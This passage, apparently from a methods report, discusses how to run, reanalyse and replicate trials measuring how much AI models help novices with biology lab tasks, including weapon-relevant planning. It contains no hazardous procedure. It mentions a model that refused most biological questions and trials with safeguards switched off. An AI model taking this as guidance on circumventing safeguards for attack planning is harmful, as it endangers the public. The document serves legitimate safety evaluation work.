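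People can also select themselves out of a trial, as happened in software research. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 20 percent. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more programmers declined to join the follow-up because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The researchers believe losing these programmers probably made AI look less useful than it was. Nobody has shown the same effect in a biology trial, but any team could look for it by recording how many people refused and why.

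### Keeping AI out of the control arm

An internet-only control arm was easy to arrange when AI was a separate website. Search engines now include AI answers, and AI systems write a growing share of what people find online. McCaslin and colleagues mention Anthropic's description of a control with "2023 level online resources", but a team can only approximate the internet of 2023. Participants may also use AI at home, whereas patients in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees remarked.

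Contamination shrinks the measured difference between the two arms. Suppose 20 percent of people would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. If a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits fully, that arm's success rate rises to 25 percent. If a fifth of the AI arm doesn't use the tool, its rate falls to 36 percent. The measured difference is then 11 percentage points, although the true effect of using AI is 20, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.44.

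If the team knows how many people in each arm used AI, it can correct the result. Here 80 percent of the AI arm and 25 percent of the control arm used it, a gap of 55 points, and dividing 11 by 0.55 recovers the original 20. Kelly and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation as a secondary check. For the main result, they recommend counting everyone in the arm they were assigned to, regardless of what they did. The correction assumes that assignment affects the result only through AI use, and it can be no more accurate than the count of people who used AI.

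Four of Active Site's 76 control participants admitted to using AI occasionally. If no others did, and those four benefited as much as participants in the AI group, contamination shrank the measured effect by about a twentieth. If 20 had used AI with the same benefit, the effect would have shrunk by about a quarter.

To prevent or detect this, practitioners have issued locked-down laptops, blocked sites on the network, scheduled the arms at different times and offered an amnesty at the end, when participants can confess without losing their pay. Bonuses for success make participants try as hard as a motivated attacker might, but they also give the control arm a reason to cheat. A second team should therefore copy the payment scheme along with the blocking software, or at least report its own.

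Teams also have to agree on what a control arm is for. If people succeed at a task 10 percent of the time using the internet without AI, 25 percent with today's publicly available AI tools and 30 percent with a new model, the new model's risk ratio is 3.0 against the first control and 1.2 against the second. The 3.0 measures what AI in general has added, and the 1.2 measures what releasing this model would add. Both are legitimate, but a headline that gives only one without naming the control could mislead in either direction.

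### Fixing the AI model

The AI arm needs the same care, since "access to a model" can mean very different things, depending most obviously on whether its safeguards are on. The biology software company LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark and refused a wide range of biological questions. LatchBio's test had no human participants, but a trial using the same model would have measured little except its refusals. That may be fine if the aim is to estimate what the public product contributes, provided users don't get round the safeguards. Estimating what the model could contribute if the safeguards failed requires a trial with them off. The Scale AI and Active Site trials differed in whether safeguards were on.

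Models also change during a trial, sometimes without notice. An interviewee who ran a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests, though its name stayed the same. If everyone gets the update on the same day, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the result describes a changing product rather than a single model. If participants get different versions at the same time, the comparison becomes unreliable.

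The remedy is for the developer to freeze one version of the model for the whole trial and identify it by an exact label. The label has to cover the developer's instructions to the model, as well as the model's filters and tools, because any of these can change the answers. The developer would also have to keep that version available after the trial ends. Without it, a second team could not rerun the trial exactly, even with all of the first team's documents. Outside researchers can do little about this without the developer's help. Even the small Los Alamos pilot depended on OpenAI for model access and technical assistance.

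### Comparing a new model with an older one

When a control group without AI is hard to maintain because nobody wants to work without it, a team can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design outside biology. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training code run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times.

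A fixed task also prevents participants from choosing different work when they have AI. In METR's earlier trial, programmers chose their own tasks, and some told METR (2026) that they attempted different ones when they had AI agents, favouring those the agents did well. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, from May 2026, METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now and on the value of their work, and shows that these three effects can differ widely. If everyone has the same task, task choice can't cause such differences.

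Biologists could easily copy the design, and Anthropic's protocol trial already did something similar by including an arm with Opus 4.6. Participants would have less reason to refuse or to cheat, though someone with the older model might still look for a newer one. But the result is a ratio of working times, which can't be pooled with a ratio of success rates. It also leaves out how much the older model helped. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, because if every model is only slightly better than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, though the total gain may be large. Including a few internet-only participants in each round would give a rough estimate of the total.

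### A shared task in every trial

The published trials have used benchmark questions, written plans and bench work, and AI helps with each to a different degree. Hong and colleagues point out that people often use benchmark scores to predict how much a model would help a novice, even though experts write most of the questions in technical terms that a novice may not know to use.

Even tasks of the same kind can give different results if they differ in difficulty. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success on every task. On a hard task, where 5 percent of the control arm succeeds, 9.5 percent of the AI arm would succeed, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. On a medium task, the rates would be 50 and 67 percent, a difference of 17 points. On an easy task, they would be 95 and 97 percent, a difference of 2 points. A team that chose the easy task could accurately report that AI made little difference.

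Time limits and laboratory layout can have similar effects. One interviewee complained that it is often unclear from model cards whether participants had a day or a week. Participants may also share equipment, and one person's contaminated workspace can spoil the next person's samples, so a crowded laboratory may have more failures than a spacious one.

Giving every team the same full set of tasks would solve most of this, but it would be expensive, and hazardous tasks would be hard to share. A cheaper option is an anchor task, a single harmless task that every team adds to its own trial with the same instructions, time limit and grading. Testing organisations do something similar when they repeat a few questions from year to year to tell whether a change in scores comes from the pupils or from the test.

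Suppose one team reports a risk ratio of 3.0 on its secret task and another reports 1.2 on a different one. If both find about 1.5 on the shared anchor task, the participants, control arms and models were probably similar, and the secret tasks explain most of the gap. If the first team finds 2.5 on the anchor and the second finds 1.1, the trials differed in some other way, and the teams should compare their recruitment and controls before debating the secret tasks. Neither team has to reveal its secret task to make this comparison.

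Active Site's results suggest that an anchor task should be neither too easy nor too hard for the control arm. Measuring liquids and DNA assembly would both be poor choices, since most of the control arm managed the first, leaving little room for improvement, and very few managed the second. Cell culture, where about half succeeded, would be far more informative but slow. For trials on paper, a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure would be cheaper. A bench team could have its participants write the same plan and then carry it out, which would also show how often a plan that passes on paper works in practice.

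With 20 people in each arm, the anchor task could reveal only large differences between teams. The task could also leak into the training data of later models, which would make AI look more helpful on it than on other tasks. Teams would need to replace it from time to time and run the old and new versions side by side once at each change.

Several of the practitioners wanted to go further and have a group of organisations build a library of shared tasks. One suggested asking experts and decision-makers before a trial how well each task represents its real-world equivalent, and recording their answers. That would make it harder to dismiss a task as unrealistic after an unwelcome result.

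### Agreeing on grades

Somebody has to choose the threshold for success even when an instrument takes the measurement. Two qualified graders can disagree about whether a written plan would work.

Grading mistakes distort the result even when they are unbiased. Suppose 10 percent of plans in the control arm and 20 percent in the AI arm are good enough. The graders can't tell the arms apart, but they pass only 80 percent of the good plans and wrongly pass 10 percent of the bad ones. They will pass 17 percent of the control arm and 24 percent of the AI arm, so the measured risk ratio will be about 1.4 instead of 2. Because most of the plans are bad, even a low rate of wrongful passes adds many to both arms. Another team with stricter graders could find a larger uplift in the same plans.

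Kelly and colleagues recommend that graders see the plans in random order, without knowing which arm each came from, and apply the same rubric to both arms. They also want teams to measure how much graders agree, for instance with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders each pass half the plans, they would agree on about half of them by chance. If they actually agree on 85 percent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

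Graders who trained together may share the same habits, so high agreement within one team is only partly reassuring. To test for shared habits, the first team can have another team grade a random sample of plans from both arms, after removing anything that identifies the arm. Suppose the first team passed 6 of 10 plans from each arm. If the second team passes 4 from each, it is simply stricter. If it passes 6 from the control arm and 3 from the AI arm, the first team may have been rewarding fluent writing. Twenty plans are too few to be conclusive, but they could show whether regrading the rest is worthwhile.

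Plans for a weapon are hard to send to another company, but the teams could at least compare their graders by exchanging plans for a harmless anchor task. This comparison would miss disagreements that arise only with dangerous material, such as how much a particular omission would matter to an attacker. To detect these, a small group of graders with access to both teams' plans would have to mark a sample from each.

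### How much to standardise

If harmonized trials all use a task that misses the step where attackers actually get stuck, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement will look like confirmation, and adding more trials will make people more confident in the error. This risk is real because the field is so small. When Paskov and colleagues asked interviewees to suggest others, the interviewees often named people already on the list. A committee drawn from that group might well agree on a standard without noticing what it had left out.

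This is a good argument against making all trials identical, but a weak one against most of the remedies here. Recording participants' experience, reporting counts and labelling the model version make it easier to find out why two trials disagree, and they don't commit anyone to a theory of how an attack would work. A faulty anchor would do limited damage if each team also ran its own tasks and based its conclusions mainly on those. Paskov and colleagues likewise call for shared tasks and conventions, but want policy to rest on several studies with complementary designs.

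Teams could reasonably standardise what they measure and report, while each chooses its own main tasks, rubrics and recruitment. The control arm is the hardest case, because results can't be compared without a common control, but a badly chosen one would bias them all. Teams with enough resources could run the agreed control and add a second of their own. In a trial of 40 people, though, a third arm would leave about 13 in each, so a small team would probably do better to keep only the agreed control and state exactly what it allowed participants to do.

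## Checking a trial by reanalysing its records

Reanalysis is usually the cheapest way to check a trial, because the second team works from existing records and doesn't have to recruit participants or equip a laboratory.

The simplest check is for the second team to rerun the original code and see whether it produces the published numbers. The team can also write its own analysis, or recode the data by going back to the notebooks or written plans and deciding again what each participant did.

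### Recoding the Active Site notebooks

The main public example is the reanalysis of the Active Site trial that Rodriguez and colleagues published in November 2026, more than fourteen months after the trial ended. They looked closely at DNA assembly, the one task in which the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm. Before the bench work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join, from a stock that included unsuitable ones, and how to join them. This only required reading sequences, so a good enough AI model could have done it for them. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step partly for that reason and partly because they could check participants' choices fairly easily in the notebooks.

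Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and Active Site judged that 56 of them had requested the correct ones. Twelve people completed the task. If 56 people had the right materials, the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 56, or 21 percent, and inexperience with laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for the correct pieces of DNA along with others. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked up what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that 27 of the 60 had combined the wrong pieces, including the four people Active Site had already marked as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 / 29 is 41 percent.

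Hong and colleagues defined the step as having "requested the correct materials", which included people who also requested several wrong ones. It was a mistake to treat the 56 people who met this definition as knowing what to do with the materials. Rerunning Active Site's code would have returned 56 again without exposing the mistake, which could be corrected only from the notebooks.

The recoding changes the explanation for the trial's low uplift. Of the 60 people, 31 ended with a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but still failed. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often recommended the wrong materials for this task, but not how many people ended up using them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also reports signs that AI modestly helped with tasks that depend on practical know-how.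 Both teams' accounts therefore allow that a better model could help more.

The main result stays the same. Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed the core sequence, and 12 people in the AI arm and 14 in the control arm completed DNA assembly. Active Site judged assembly by sequencing the finished DNA, so the assembly counts don't depend on how anyone coded an earlier step.

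A rough calculation shows why the explanation still matters. If all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32 percent) would have completed the task. The control arm's rate was 18 percent, so the risk ratio would have been about 1.8 instead of the 0.85 that Active Site observed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but nobody can test it with the old records, because no one in the trial used those models.

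The 41 percent is also an upper limit, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because people with unworkable plans might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who worked out the right combination may have been more careful workers in general. Coding only the last attempt could also inflate the figure, because someone who tried the right combination, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong one would count as having an unworkable plan. If there were six such people, the success rate among everyone who tried a workable plan would be 12 / 35, or 34 percent.

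The recoded counts cover only the AI arm, and they can't show what difference AI made without matching counts for the control arm. The published results fit both of the following possibilities. If 35 control participants had used a workable plan, their success rate at the bench would be 14 / 35, or 40 percent, about the same as in the AI arm. But more of them would have chosen correctly than in the AI arm, so AI would appear to have made the choice harder. If only 20 had used a workable plan, AI would appear to have helped people choose, but the control arm would have done much better at the bench, with 14 successes out of 20.

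Hong and colleagues reported that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates. But that comparison has the same weakness as the original count, because one arm may have been more inclined to request extra pieces. The step is also one of the 21 steps, out of 22, on which the AI arm led. The control participants kept notebooks too, so a second team could settle the question by applying the same rules to both arms' notebooks.

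Hong and colleagues thank two of the reanalysts, Jon Sanders for help with the trial's design and operations and Nelly Mak for comments on the manuscript. Mak had also taken a public position on the question nine days earlier, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which warned against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. None of this makes the counts wrong, and familiarity with the trial probably helped the reanalysts understand its records. But these connections and Mak's earlier position are a good reason to have someone with no connection to either team recode a sample of the notebooks.

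### A disputed count at Los Alamos

In the text of *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the control arm's successes add up to two, but the stated total is three. The paper's table of each participant's results largely explains the discrepancy.

In the table, three control participants completed all three days of work, one on the first attempt and two on the second. A laboratory test then detected the intended protein for only two of them. The total of three therefore counts people who finished the steps, while the sum of two matches the number with confirmed protein. The AI arm has the same problem, with four people finishing and three having confirmed protein.

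| What counts as success | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the steps, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Product confirmed, first attempt | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2.0 |
| Finished the steps, either attempt | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.33 |
| Product confirmed, either attempt | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

The paper's methods section defines success as detecting the protein, so the last row best summarises the whole trial. Comparing four successes in the AI arm with two in the control arm would give a risk ratio of 2.0, but those counts use different definitions of success. If both arms are judged by the same definition, they differ by one person after two attempts, whichever definition is used.

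Two control participants who had passed the first day went straight to the second day on their next attempt, while a third repeated the first day, as did both AI participants who tried again. The reason isn't in the table but may be in the laboratory's notes. Even so, ten rows of harmless pass-or-fail results were enough to resolve the main inconsistency, and no one had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read them.

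### How far analysts of the same data diverge

A second team can also reach a different answer when neither team has made a mistake. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and the odds ratios across all 29 ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that differences in expertise did not explain the variation in this and two similar studies.

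In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently tested one claim from each study, and other researchers judged whether the analysts' statistics were appropriate. Only about a third of the reanalyses closely matched the original result. Aczel and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a result from a single analysis would hold under a different one.

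Results were better in a project that stayed closer to the original analyses. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) checked 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. They reproduced more than 85 percent of the claims. When they varied the analysis, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction, and the median effect was 99 percent of the published one. More experienced teams found less robustness, so a quick check by junior staff may overstate how robust a result is.

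An earlier version of that work, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reports coding errors in about 25 percent of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. The rate of reproduction can still be high because faulty code gives the same wrong answer every time it runs. To find the error, someone has to read the code or write new code from the description of the method.

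These figures probably overstate how much analysts would disagree about a randomized uplift trial. Many of the social-science studies compare groups that differed to begin with, so analysts have to decide which differences to adjust for. Random assignment removes most of those decisions. The field may also matter, since *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that the results of a set of medical papers mostly held up under alternative analyses, unlike those from social science.

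Analysts can still disagree somewhat about the results of a randomized trial. In Active Site's cell culture task, 53 of the 77 people in the AI arm succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 in the control arm. Hong and colleagues had originally registered a two-proportion z-test, but they calculated both of their P values for this task with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. They got 0.059 with everyone included and 0.025 among regular attenders. With everyone included, the z-test in its simplest form gives about 0.042, and a two-sided version, which also allows for the possibility that AI did harm, gives 0.084.

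Two of these four P values fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Hong and colleagues had a good reason to change the test, since so few people completed most of the tasks, and they made the change before they knew who was in which arm. But a second team that used the original test could announce a significant result and appear to have overturned the first team's finding. Both teams would do better to report the counts and the size of the effect, which do not depend on the choice of test.

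A second team should reproduce the published figure before trying alternatives. Otherwise, it cannot tell how much of any disagreement comes from the alternative methods and how much from failing to match the original analysis. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI to test 304 published claims in many different ways, and for 27 percent of them the median result pointed in the opposite direction from the original. However, the study had this problem for 176 of the claims, because it could not reproduce their main estimates.

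AI may make such checks much cheaper. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes giving language models the original data from published studies and instructing them to test a claim with their own analysis, without copying the published statistic. A model could reanalyse a secret trial's data on the first team's computers, so that fewer outsiders would need to see the data. The check would be less convincing if a developer used its own model to check its own trial.

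### What a reanalysis cannot find

A reanalysis uses the same participants as the original trial, so it can't show whether they were typical or whether the result was due to chance. Almost 90 percent of Active Site's participants studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A second team could compare them with the few who did not, but the notebooks contain nothing about people who never applied. If the nine people who completed the core sequence happened to be unusually able, every careful reanalysis would still arrive at the same count.

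A badly chosen task is just as hard to correct. Experts reading the protocol could object that Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they couldn't tell from the records how many participants would have succeeded at those steps, or whether AI would have helped.

A second team has a better chance of detecting AI use in the control arm. Active Site ran monitoring software on the devices it issued, so the second team could compare the logs with the admissions of the four participants who said they had used AI. But the logs would not cover a participant's own phone at home, so an empty log is weak evidence that nobody cheated.

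The records themselves can also contain errors. At Los Alamos, staff helped participants who were stuck, and a reanalyst could allow for this only if someone had written down who received help and how much. A notebook may describe what a participant meant to do instead of what they did. Video or stored samples could sometimes show what the participant did, if the first team had kept them.

### What the second team needs to see

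Different errors require different records, and the more revealing records are usually harder to share.

| Records | What a second team can check |
|---|---|
| Results for each participant | Arithmetic, definitions of success, choice of statistical test |
| Full dataset, code and dated study plan | Coding errors, treatment of dropouts, changes to endpoints |
| Notebooks or written plans, with the grading rules | Whether the first team coded each success and failure correctly |
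| Chat and device logs | What the AI advised, and AI use in the control arm |

Active Site's list of public material includes neither the notebooks nor the chat logs that Rodriguez and colleagues used. The tasks were harmless, so the main concern in sharing those records was participants' privacy. In a trial that asks people to plan a biological attack, the records in the third and fourth rows of the table contain the most dangerous material. A team running such a trial could still share each participant's results with identifying details removed, which would be enough for the kind of check that resolved the Los Alamos count.

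If a second team gets the notebooks, it should get them from both arms and code them without knowing which arm each came from. It should write its coding rules in advance and have two people apply them separately. Chat logs immediately reveal who was in the AI arm, so nobody coding the notebooks should open the logs until the coding is finished.

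## Exact reruns compared with independently designed studies

Finding out whether the first team was unlucky with its participants or chose the wrong task requires a new trial. This can be a direct replication, which copies the original design, or a conceptual replication, which uses a new one. Independently designed trials catch more kinds of error, and the average of several is usually more accurate than the average of several reruns. However, this advantage is small with only two trials, and it shrinks when the designers think alike and make the same mistakes. A surprising result is also easier to explain in an exact rerun, because hardly anything has changed.

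### Why rerunning a design preserves its errors

A simple model splits a trial's estimate of uplift into four parts:

estimate = true effect + design error + team error + sampling noise

The true effect is what decision-makers want to know, such as how much a model would help a novice carry out a real attack. Design error is the difference between the true effect and what the design would measure with unlimited participants and flawless execution. It can come from a task that skips the hardest step or from recruiting the wrong kind of novice. Team error comes from how one team carries out the design, such as how much its staff help participants or how strictly its graders apply the rubric. Sampling noise is chance variation in who volunteers, which arm they join and how well they perform on the day.

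When several teams run the same design, their team errors and noise tend to cancel out in the average, but the design error remains however many trials there are, because it is the same in each one. When each team uses its own design, the design errors also tend to cancel out, provided they are independent and not all biased in the same direction.

This example uses the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, because errors that multiply or divide the ratio then add or subtract. Doubling the ratio adds 0.69 to its logarithm, and halving it subtracts 0.69. The example uses standard deviations of 0.4 for design error, 0.2 for team error and 0.6 for noise. The noise figure is close to the value of about 0.61 implied by the interval that Hong and colleagues reported for the core sequence in Active Site's trial. The other two figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for uplift trials.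 A design error of 0.4 would multiply or divide the risk ratio by about 1.5.

The variances of independent errors add, and here they are 0.16 for design and 0.04 and 0.36 for the other two sources. Averaging five trials of the same design reduces only the last two, so the total variance is 0.16 + (0.04 + 0.36) / 5 = 0.24 and the typical error, its square root, is 0.49. Averaging five trials with independent designs divides all three variances by five, which gives a total of 0.112 and a typical error of 0.33. If the five designs share half of the design variance, averaging does not reduce that 0.08, and the typical error is 0.42.

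| Number of trials | Same design | Designs sharing half the design variance | Independent designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

With five trials, reruns would typically miss the true risk ratio by a factor of about 1.6, and independent designs by a factor of about 1.4. With two trials, the typical error in the log risk ratio would be 0.60 for reruns and 0.53 for independent designs, a difference too small to decide between them. On these assumptions, the error from reruns cannot fall below 0.4, so four independent designs, with an error of 0.37, would be more accurate than any number of reruns.

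The advantage of independent designs over exact reruns grows as individual trials become more precise. In Active Site's cell culture task, about half or more of the participants in each arm succeeded, and the published counts imply noise of only about 0.13. With that noise and the same assumed design and team errors, five reruns would leave an error of 0.41, while five independent designs would leave an error of 0.21.

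Reruns can also make people too confident. Suppose AI access makes no difference, but a flaw in the design inflates the risk ratio by a factor of 1.5. Twenty reruns would then average about 1.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1.1 to 2.0. The interval accounts for team error and noise but not for the flaw, so readers would wrongly conclude that AI access provided uplift.

### What large replication projects found

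Most of the evidence on replication comes from psychology and the social sciences, where many findings have failed even a close rerun. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology papers, and The New York Times (2026) reports that 39 percent matched the original results. Brian Nosek, who led that project, later worked with cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results were reproduced.

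*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. It used the original materials where possible, and typically had enough data to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size. It found a statistically significant effect in the same direction for about 49 percent of the papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

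That success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. Two teams planning to rerun an uplift trial would therefore need to agree beforehand on what counts as a match.

These rates do not apply directly to uplift trials. Tyner and colleagues tested only positive findings, which are more likely than other results to be partly due to chance, so they expected some effects to shrink. Active Site's main result was not positive, and Tyner and colleagues did not estimate how often such results replicate.

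*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell et al., 2018) measured how much results vary when different sites follow the same protocol. It repeated 28 psychology findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries, running each protocol in about 60 separate samples. Fifteen of the findings replicated. Results were mostly similar across sites. The standard deviation between sites, in units of Cohen's d, exceeded 0.2 for only one effect and was around 0.1 for eight others. Staff have less influence on short psychology tasks than on eight weeks of laboratory work, so results could vary more between teams in a wet-lab trial.

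*Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct comparison between reruns and new designs. Landy and colleagues recruited 15 research teams and gave them five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious bias. The teams did not know the direction of the original results or the methods used to obtain them. Including the original materials, the project had 64 designs, all short online studies. Landy and colleagues ran every design themselves and assigned participants to the designs at random, so recruitment and execution could not explain differences between the results.

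Landy and colleagues found that all five original findings held up when they combined the results of two runs of the original materials, but only two held up across the full set of designs. For four of the five questions, different designs in the first run produced significant effects in opposite directions.

One of the failures shows how rerunning a study can repeat its flaws. The original researchers asked people whether they agreed, for example, that they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings they could not prevent. Most people agreed, and they agreed again in both new runs. People showed no general tendency to admit to such feelings when asked the other teams' questions. Landy and colleagues suspect that qualifiers such as "sometimes" had nudged people towards agreeing, both in the original study and in the reruns.

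When Landy and colleagues repeated all 64 designs with about 7,500 new people, the new effects and the original ones had a correlation of 0.92. The results depended far more on the design than on who took part. No team was consistently better at producing large effects, and leaving out the 18 designs that outside scientists had rated least informative hardly changed the conclusions. A developer probably couldn't avoid this dependence on design by hiring a well-regarded team.

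These projects also allow a rough check on the errors assumed in the worked example. Multiplying Cohen's d by about 1.8 gives a log odds ratio, which is close to a log risk ratio when successes are rare. The variation of about 0.1 between sites in Many Labs 2 becomes 0.18, near the assumed team error of 0.2. In the study by Landy and colleagues, the variation between designs becomes roughly 0.25 to 1.4 for the four questions measured in Cohen's d, so the assumed design error of 0.4 is towards the low end. Psychology questionnaires differ greatly from laboratory work, so this comparison shows only that the assumed errors are not implausibly large.

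A survey of 86 such projects, *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, similarly reports that differences in design and in analysis each add at least as much variation as sampling does, while differences between populations add less. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, object that any such judgement depends on which populations the researchers compared. This matters for uplift trials because if two teams recruit undergraduates in different cities, close agreement between their results reveals little about older people with no scientific training.

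Some of the variation between designs may be real rather than error. The model assumes a single true effect, but AI may help more with cell culture than with DNA assembly. Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) warns that researchers who average conceptual replications often ignore such differences. If one task has a risk ratio of 3.0 and another has 0.8, their average on the log scale is about 1.5, which doesn't describe either task. A developer deciding on safeguards would want to know about the task with the ratio of 3.0, so teams should publish the result for each design alongside any average.

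### Independent teams can make the same mistake

Separate teams may make the same errors. Software engineers learned this from multi-version programming, in which several people independently write the same program and a computer uses the majority answer. The method works well if the programs rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases.

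Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. Based on the paper's figures, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults occurred at both universities. Several students, for example, forgot one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. The student with the most experience of similar software made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes one-off slips but not common misconceptions.

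The same could happen with uplift trials. Reviewers of a protocol will probably notice a missing time limit, but they may not question a belief they share with the team. If everyone in the field thinks novices are held back by a lack of bench skill, several teams might independently choose tasks that test it, and all of them would miss any help that AI gives with planning.

Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had misdescribed their work. They had tested one small program and concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to uplift trials, because the students all worked from the same specification, while teams designing their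 own trials can define the task differently.

Small differences between teams may not prevent shared errors. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how and where programmers work would do little to reduce joint failures. A second uplift team in another country, with similar training and the same reading list, might therefore be less independent than its location suggests.

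AI could make the problem worse. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying multi-version programming again because language models have made programs so cheap to write. Uplift teams may also be tempted to let a language model draft their tasks or grade their plans, and two teams that use the same model will probably miss the same things.

Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for ways all copies of a system could fail together, then change the designs to prevent it. Uplift teams could similarly list their main assumptions, such as that participants receive all their materials or have only one day. A coordinator could then ask at least one team to drop each assumption. The teams would not have to show one another their tasks, and most items on the list would not be hazardous.

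### Interpreting a failed replication

Defenders of direct replication argue that a conceptual replication can never clearly fail. Suppose a developer finds no uplift, and a second team using a different task finds a risk ratio of 2. The developer can say the new task was easier, the participants were more skilled or the graders were too generous. If the second team had also found no uplift, the developer could have counted that as confirmation. Landy and colleagues warn that researchers may therefore dismiss failed conceptual replications or leave them unpublished. The published evidence would then look more consistent than the full set of results.

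Defenders of varied designs reply that an exact rerun repeats any flaws in the original study. Tyner and colleagues, whose project consisted largely of close reruns, agree that an original study and its replication may share faulty measures or other weaknesses, and so both produce the same misleading result.

Exact reruns are also open to arguments about changed methods, because no rerun is completely exact. Tyner and colleagues describe a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its example. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the original study used Obama. An uplift team faces the same problem with the control arm's internet access. The websites available in the original trial have changed, and someone has to decide whether "internet access" meant those sites or whatever people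 can find today.

Agreement between two trials is more convincing when their designs differ, because a single flaw is less likely to explain both results. Disagreement is easier to interpret when the second trial is an exact rerun of the first, because the remaining explanations are chance, the way one team ran its trial, and any differences nobody noticed. Secrecy makes disagreement between different designs especially hard to judge, because outsiders cannot see what the second team changed.

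A second team can avoid much of this argument by running both designs at once, much as Landy and colleagues did. It would recruit one pool of people, randomly assign half to the original task and half to its own new task, and give AI access to half of each group. If AI helps with the new task but not with the original, the difference between the tasks is the likely reason. If it helps with both, the first team's different result probably came from its participants, execution or luck. Each comparison has only half the participants, however, so small trials would seldom give a clear answer.

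Forecasts could also help. Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to predict the result of each study from its materials, and the average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the measured effects. The scientists also predicted differences between designs for the same question better than chance. A few biologists with access to both protocols could record how much uplift they expect from each. If they expect the change of task to make no difference, the first team will find it harder to blame the task for a different result.

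### Which check suits which error

| Error | Reanalysis | Exact rerun by another team | Independent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in code or in counting successes | Usually finds them | May give a different result without showing why | May give a different result without showing why |
| Luck in a small sample | Cannot find it | Best check, if the rerun is large enough | Helps, but the changed design may also explain a difference |
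| One team's execution, such as too much help from staff | Finds it only if someone recorded it | Good check | Helps, but the cause is harder to identify |
| A grading rubric that rewards the wrong things | Finds it if independent experts regrade the work | Repeats it | Good check, if the new rubric differs |
| An unrealistic task or the wrong participants | Rarely finds it | Repeats it | Best check |
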